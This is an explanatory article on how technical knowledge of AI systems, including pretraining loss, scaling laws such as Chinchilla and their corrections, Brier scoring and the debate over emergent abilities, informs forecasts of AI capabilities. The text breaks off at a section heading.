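# How technical knowledge of AI systems informs forecasts of their capabilities

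## What is being forecast and what technical knowledge could add

Forecasts of AI capabilities are predictions about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, such as pass a certain exam, write working software without help, or carry out a week of scientific research. Companies use them to decide whether a new system will repay its cost, and governments use them to decide which rules they will need and how soon. Some forecasters work from the public record of past progress, or from general good judgement. Others work from technical facts about the systems, such as how engineers build them, how much computation goes into them, and how their errors shrink as the systems grow. Past predictions can help show whether the technical approach gives better forecasts, and which other approaches it improves on. Understanding those predictions takes some knowledge of how the systems are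 developed, because different forecasts concern different stages of the process.

### How a language model is made

Most of these forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

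Developers set the parameters in two stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining. The model assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model picks up whatever helps with this prediction, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or chemistry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls this training a predictor on a very large corpus of data. He regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process produces.

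Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. The harness is the software around a finished model, which might let it run programs or open files.

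The usual measure of pretraining is loss, also called log-perplexity: the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that a model gives the words these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Word that comes next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
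|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is the average of the last column, (3.00 + 1.61 + 4.61) / 3, or about 3.07. The negative logarithm is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the right words that the model rated least likely add the most to the loss. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, the loss would fall to 2.61. Perplexity puts the same quantity on another scale by raising *e* to the power of the loss. Here that gives about 21.5, which means the first model is about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among 21 or 22 words. Developers do the same calculation over a far larger body of held-out text.

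A loss figure means little without knowing which text it was measured on. Code is more predictable than poetry, and if a model splits text into longer tokens, each longer token is harder to predict. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) raises this as one of two obvious problems with comparing companies by loss. The other is that loss covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

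### From money to useful work

Most people outside a laboratory want to forecast what useful work AI systems can do, which is several steps removed from loss. Money buys chips, electricity, data and the time of researchers who look for better methods. Chips, data and methods together determine the loss. Loss and post-training largely determine scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmark scores are imperfect evidence of how well a system can do useful work. A forecast can go wrong at any of these steps.

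Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies seldom publish the figure, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), that was far less than outsiders had assumed.

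Data and methods are even harder to count. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate their effects. They took a published model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. A forecaster who counted only chips would have missed both gains. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model takes, so the exact split may not hold at full size.

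The link from loss to benchmark scores is the most in doubt. Faisal reports scores that Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks to estimate a single ECI score for each model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
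| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss are 22 points apart, and the model with the lowest loss comes third, so a forecaster who knew the loss of all four models in advance, to three decimal places, would still have ranked them wrongly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

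Loss is still useful for forecasting capabilities. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines 19 models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss after pretraining and its release date, and the formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best such models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so lower pretraining loss leaves roughly half of the progress unexplained. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. The formula also doesn't address an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, who remarked of OpenAI's loss chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

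A forecast of a benchmark score could be exactly right and still give a reader the wrong idea of how much programming an AI agent can take over. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents repair faults in real software projects, and a repair passes if the project's automatic tests pass. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that the maintainers of those projects would have rejected about half of the passing repairs by recent agents.

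### Conditional and dated forecasts

A forecast can be conditional, such as "A model trained with this much compute will score 54% on this mathematics test," or dated, such as "A model will score 54% by 2028." People often treat the two as interchangeable, but they differ greatly.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give a careful example of a conditional forecast. They collected scores for thousands of post-trained models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve that estimates, for any given amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP the curves give 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They then fitted curves to the models of one period and checked them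 against the models of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the curve kept shifting upward because newer models scored higher with the same compute. Even a conditional forecast can therefore become outdated, since it assumes the post-training methods of its time.

A dated forecast also needs a forecast of the inputs. In an invented example, the largest model so far used 10^25 FLOP, and a forecaster has good reason to think a certain score will take 10^27, a hundred times more. If the compute of the largest models grows fourfold a year, the score arrives in about 3.3 years. If it only doubles each year, the score takes 6.6 years. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, shortens the wait further. With a threefold fall each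 year on top of the fourfold growth, the score arrives in less than two years. The technical claim about the hundredfold gap is the same in all three cases. The rest depends on budgets, chip factories, power stations and the luck of researchers, and a machine-learning expert may know no more than an economist about most of these. When a dated forecast misses, it is worth checking whether the error was in the technical claim or in the forecast of inputs.

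### Kinds of technical knowledge

Forecasters have drawn on at least four kinds of technical fact, and they support rather different claims.

Knowledge of architecture concerns how the network is built and what it was trained to do. A standard language model, for instance, does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. People have mostly used facts like this to argue that models of a certain design will never manage some task. Knowledge of compute and data concerns how many chips a company has, how long they ran, and how much text exists. These quantities measure only the size of the effort, so forecasters need other information to predict capabilities from them.

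Scaling curves are one way to apply technical knowledge to forecasts. They are formulas, fitted to results from smaller models, for how loss or some other measure changes with model size, data or compute. Forecasting from measured performance requires hardly any understanding of how the systems work, since the forecaster just plots past test scores against time and extends the line. Measured performance counts as technical knowledge mainly because choosing tests and interpreting their results well takes expertise.

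Inside access to unreleased results might be a fifth kind. The loss curve Anthropic published in December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November, that the public had never seen. The November model scored well above the company's best released model, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An employee who predicted in November that a stronger model was possible would have been describing one that already existed. Such access is an advantage, perhaps the largest of all for forecasts a few months ahead. But because the advantage comes from information about existing results, a good record from insiders does not show that their theories of AI are right.

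### Scoring a forecast

The common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the example below, four imaginary forecasters answer three questions, A, B and C, each about whether a model will pass a certain mark on some benchmark within a year. Models passed the mark on A and B but not on C.

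| Forecaster | A (yes) | B (yes) | C (no) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "Nothing changes" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| "The trend continues" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Skilled generalist | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The expert's score is the average of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09. Taken alone it looks impressive, far better than guessing and far better than assuming that nothing will change. Yet a ruler laid along last year's results did better still, so in this example the expertise added nothing. That is why a fair test needs simple rivals. (Three questions would prove little in any case. Questions about AI also tend to come out together, since one new training method can lift every benchmark at once, and thirty of them from the same year may amount to only a handful of independent tests.)

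Because AI moves so fast, a forecast can easily beat the assumption that nothing will change. It is harder to beat the assumption that the trend will continue, but using that baseline requires choosing a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to earlier data only, then measured the curve's average error on later models, chiefly those released in the next six months. On three of the measures, the best performer was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer. On the fourth, a single straight line did best. Nobody could have drawn the steeper line in early 2024, because no company had yet released a reasoning model. Technical knowledge could improve a forecast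 in such a case, since someone who knew what the laboratories were trying might have had grounds to expect a break in the trend.

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for compute. They compared the S-shaped curve with a flat line that ignores compute and predicts the same top score for every model. On later models, the flat line's calibration error, the gap between the intended and actual share of models under the line, averaged 3.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for the curve. Knowing the compute therefore helped modestly. The test was also fairly easy, because the forecasts extended only about three months ahead and only to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered. Forecasts about the most advanced systems have to go beyond that range of compute.

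Psychologists who study prediction distinguish between the inside view and the outside view. Forecasters taking the inside view reason from the particulars of the case, such as the design, the training method and the obstacles. Those taking the outside view ask how similar cases usually turn out. Most technical arguments about AI take the inside view, trend lines take the outside view, and scaling curves have elements of both. Skilled generalists tend to start with the outside view and then adjust. The best known are the superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, usually without special training in them. If they only match the experts' accuracy on AI, technical knowledge may still have been useful, because the generalists can read the experts' papers and may have used what they learned.

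## Predicting the loss of GPT-4 before it was trained

Scaling laws have given technical forecasters their clearest successes. The best known concerns GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's final loss without using any partial results from the run. They fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models that they had already trained by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A graph in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the finished model's loss very close to that curve.

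A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat, so engineers have to choose most of the settings on small models and trust that the choices carry over. They can check the large run against a forecast of its loss. If the loss drifts away from the forecast, something has probably gone wrong in the training.

### Fitting and extending the curve

To fit a scaling law, developers train several small models with different amounts of compute, measure the loss of each on the same held-out text, and search for a formula that passes close to all the points. Then they put the large model's planned compute into the formula to predict its loss. OpenAI's formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and a, b and c are constants found by the fit. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain of the next word.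 The term aC^b is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. It is a power law with a negative exponent, so it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in C.

Suppose that four small models have these (invented) losses:

| Compute, as a share of the planned run | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000,000 | 2.805 | |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.392 | 0.413 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.065 | 0.327 |
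| 1/10,000 | 1.805 | 0.260 |

Each fall is about 79% of the one before. If the pattern holds, the next four tenfold steps will lower the loss by 0.207, 0.164, 0.130 and 0.104, and the planned run will finish at 1.20. (The formula behind these numbers is 0.4 × C^−0.1 + 0.8, with C as a share of the planned run.)

A forecaster who forgot the floor would plot the same points on logarithmic scales and draw a straight line through the first and the last. The line misses the two points in between by little more than 1%, but it predicts a loss of 1.00 for the full run, about 16% too low. The same problem occurs with real models. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor put the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model about 0.50 too low. A formula with one more constant cut the average error on larger models from 22% to 6% in one set and from 22% to 10% in another. So it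 helps to know that text contains some uncertainty no model can remove, because a trend line alone doesn't account for it.

The GPT-4 forecast has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate but gave no error figure, and it did not disclose the model's size or compute. The held-out text was the company's own code, which outsiders cannot see. The forecast was also conditional and covered only loss, so it did not predict what the model would be able to do, although the team separately predicted a coding score.

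### Dividing a budget between size and data

A curve that depends only on compute cannot tell a developer how to spend it. The same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind to find the best split. They modelled the loss as

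L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is again the floor. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss that comes from limited training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. For a similar amount of compute, the analysis recommended a model about a quarter of the size with about four times the data. The researchers trained one and called it Chinchilla. The formula gives these figures for the two:

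| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

(The entries in Chinchilla's column differ from their total by 0.001 because of rounding.) Most of Gopher's removable loss came from training on too little text. Making the model a quarter of the size adds 0.031 to the loss, and training it on more text removes 0.088.

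Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. In 2021, 73 people had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early. Hoffmann and colleagues were fairly careful about how much this proved. They had only two comparable runs at that scale, and the two models differed in smaller ways too, such as the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

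### The earlier law that made models too large

Gopher's proportions were normal for their time because of an earlier scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) had shown that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, a broad finding that has held up. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, while changing the network's shape hardly affected it.

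The advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) on how to divide compute between model size and data has not held up. The paper concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute should build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' result, both should grow about tenfold. Developers broadly followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which is between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

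The same method had given very different answers, which Hoffmann and colleagues attributed to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, but the 2020 experiments had used the same long schedule for every model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and other explanations in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 set-up as closely as they could, then corrected one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and the exponent is that power.

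| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiments | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without the matched schedule | 0.497 |

(The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit gave 0.88, which they then adjusted for an effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes per step.)

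The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the other three faults account for nearly all of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, this omission understates the compute of the larger models by around 10% and that of the smallest by around 90%. In their 2020 experiments, Kaplan and colleagues also fixed the length of warmup, the opening stage in which the learning rate gradually rises. For small models, warmup could last longer than the whole of the ideal training run. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred training steps.

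All three faults affected the small models most, so they raised one end of the line more than the other. An error of the same proportion at every size would not have changed the line's slope or the advice on how to divide extra compute. The forecast extended the wrong slope to models more than a hundred times larger than any in the experiments. The problem was not visible in the original graph because the points lay neatly on a line.

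### An error in Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake, though a less serious one. They estimated the best split in three ways. Two took it more or less directly from the training runs, but the third used the formula and gave a different answer. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although they had used 20.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. Without the original data, they recovered 245 data points from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because its data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. That rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

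The rest came from the fitting program, which searches for the constants by making many small improvements. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points when they should have added them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best answer, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

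The corrected fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. It gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the direct methods, so the decision to build Chinchilla was sound. With these constants, the predicted loss is still lower for Chinchilla (1.974) than for Gopher (2.000), but the gap is less than half of what it was under the original fit.

The losses predicted from the two sets of constants also differ more as models grow. The difference is 0.037 for Chinchilla. For a model ten times larger trained on ten times the data, the published constants give a loss of 1.814 and the corrected ones 1.886, a difference of 0.072. With unlimited compute, the difference would be 0.13, the gap between the two loss floors. Anyone who used the published formula to estimate the remaining room for improvement would have been too optimistic.

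### What has to stay the same

A scaling law describes models made by one method. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the models normally have to share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in size and amount of data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that changing the data or the optimization can change the curve itself. OpenAI controlled every run used to predict GPT-4's loss and kept the method fixed. An outsider forecasting the next model from the last one usually can't assume the method stayed the same. The company may well have changed its data, its architecture or both, and algorithmic progress consists of such changes.

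The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs all used less than one full pass through their data, so their formula does not cover developers who run short of text and have to repeat it.

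Researchers have tried to loosen these conditions by adding terms to the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) includes the quality of the text and how often training repeats it. It predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters on unfamiliar mixtures of data, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. The added terms keep a forecast accurate under more kinds of change, but only those that researchers anticipated and ran experiments on.

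### How far small experiments reach

The best public test so far comes from Marin, an open research project that released the Delphi models in 2026. Its researchers published their forecast before the outcome was known, which OpenAI had not done. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, they predicted the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens to within 0.2%, using experiments with 300 times less compute. OpenAI extrapolated across a larger gap, ten-thousandfold, but Marin's details are public. The largest Delphi run used 10^23 FLOP, less than Gopher, so it tested the method well below the scale of today's leading models.

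The loss curve is so flat at large scales that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about 2.1 times the compute. By the same conversion, Delphi's 0.2% error in loss corresponds to roughly 15% of the compute, which is still very good. The law in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. That may be good enough for comparing ways to use scarce data, which is the paper's purpose, but predictions with that much error would be useless for planning a run like GPT-4's.

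Delphi's researchers may also have been somewhat lucky in their choice of curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, including Delphi's. They then searched for other constants that fit the same data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 for one set and 146 for another, with the other two in between. These are the extremes of what the data allow, and a typical fit will do better. Still, a forecaster who reports a single curve hides this range, which Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm to find.

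Changing the formula can matter as much as changing the constants. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. In one test it cut the error on the most distant runs to about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another it made almost no difference. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used Hoffmann and colleagues' data to fit formulas to the models with up to 4 billion parameters and predict the loss of the larger ones. A power law was off by 1.34% on average and a gently curved surface by 0.79%. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed some curvature but left it for later work.

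Very small models can also be informative, but they require more care than most researchers have given them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters under many different settings for the learning rate and similar choices. With 4 settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. This much tuning is practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

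Even the well-tuned law held for only about a tenfold increase in size. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, mostly because each sample implied a different floor for the loss. Small models are far above that floor, so their results provide little information about where it is. Lourie and colleagues recommend using such experiments to compare designs near the sizes tested, and they distrust long extrapolations. Companies also use scaling laws to make design choices. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a scaling-based framework that guides pretraining decisions.

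### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers have proposed several theories of why these curves have the shape they do, but none is accepted. According to the quantization model, a network learns many small, separate skills, starting with those most often needed to predict the text. If the usefulness of the skills falls as a power law, with a few needed constantly and a great many needed rarely, then the loss will fall as a power law too. A theory that Kaplan helped to develop relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) and *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) use simplified learning systems to derive the power law from statistical patterns in the data.

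These accounts can explain a power law after the fact, but forecasters still get the constants from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues drew on theory when they chose the form of their equation. Results for much simpler, two-layer networks suggested an exponent of one half for model size, and known limits on the training procedure allowed at most one half for data. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models, acknowledges that practitioners understand much of this from experience but not very well in theory. So when a laboratory changes its training recipe, nobody can calculate the new floor and exponents from first principles, and the laboratory has to estimate them from another set of small training runs.

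## The dispute over emergent abilities and the step from loss to test scores

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because loss changes smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often jump suddenly. The models in one family may fail at arithmetic at several sizes and then succeed at the next, even though their loss has fallen steadily. If abilities really arrive like this, a good forecast of loss won't help much in predicting what a new model can do. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether the jumps are real, and several groups have tried to predict test scores.

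### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays at the level of random guessing and then rises sharply. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

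| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

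The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the last test, Word in Context. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual one-directional design and did better than chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute. The developers' diagnosis was wrong, and a trend line through the earlier scores would also have failed to predict the improvement.

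The compute figures in the table are not fixed thresholds. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. One method of training models to follow instructions at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

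### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models improve steadily and the scoring makes this improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

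| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first improvement removes three errors per answer and adds 11 points to the score. The last removes less than one error and adds 55 points. A small test makes the jump look sharper still. With 100 questions, the weakest model has about a 90% chance of getting none right, so it would probably look completely incapable. (Real models' errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the resulting curve looks much like the published ones.)

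Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because a model gets full credit when it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, an increase in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same outputs, the jumps turned into smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, for which Wei had labelled the emergent abilities by hand. Two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of those abilities.

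Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in a small image network, which improved steadily at recognising handwritten digits as it grew. When they gave it credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They concluded that the reported emergent abilities of language models may come from the researchers' choice of measure, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

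### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving while the scores were still near chance. They pointed out that this improvement did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise.

Wei developed this point in a reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is hardly more useful than a wild guess. Wei wrote that a smoother measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the all-or-nothing score, but that there was no substantial evidence that they could. Wei also cited one task, transcription in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself had a large kink.

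Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts the metric argument but questions how much it helps a forecaster. An athlete's jumping height rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are like the hurdle, since one wrong step can ruin the result. If forecasters knew the steps and the model's reliability on each, they could work out the chance of success much as in the table above, but often nobody knows how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it.

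Other researchers found jumps that remained under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, over the course of pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve sharply only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Forecasters can predict loss fairly well, so this threshold would be useful to them, but they can identify it only after some model has crossed it.

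*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models that learn addition and scored each by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no cut-off. The scores still formed two clusters, one for models that had learned addition and one for those that had not. Models trained in the same way could end up in either cluster, so chance partly determines whether a run acquires an ability, and even an ideal forecast would have to be a probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

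### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4's abilities

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems where a solution passes if the program works. OpenAI based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The researchers let the small models try each problem many times, so they could measure pass rates too low to detect from a single attempt. They then averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems, and found that this average falls roughly as a power law in compute. Suppose it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in compute. A small model that passes 10% of the time has a value of 2.30. With ten times the compute, the value is 1.54 and the pass rate is 22%. With a thousand times the compute, the value is 0.68 and the pass rate is 51%.

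OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The forecast therefore succeeded on abilities that the smaller models already had to a slight degree. It did not test whether anyone could predict an ability that was not yet measurable in those models.

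Another result in the same report went against the trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and its result and must judge whether taking the bet was a good decision given the odds. In the solved examples that come first, the good bets win and the bad ones lose. A model can therefore wrongly learn to judge by the result and fail on the final question, where a good bet loses or a bad one wins.

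Several earlier OpenAI models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already reported such reversals. A forecaster who knew that paper had some reason to distrust the trend, but no way to calculate where it would turn.

### From compute to a score, in one step or two

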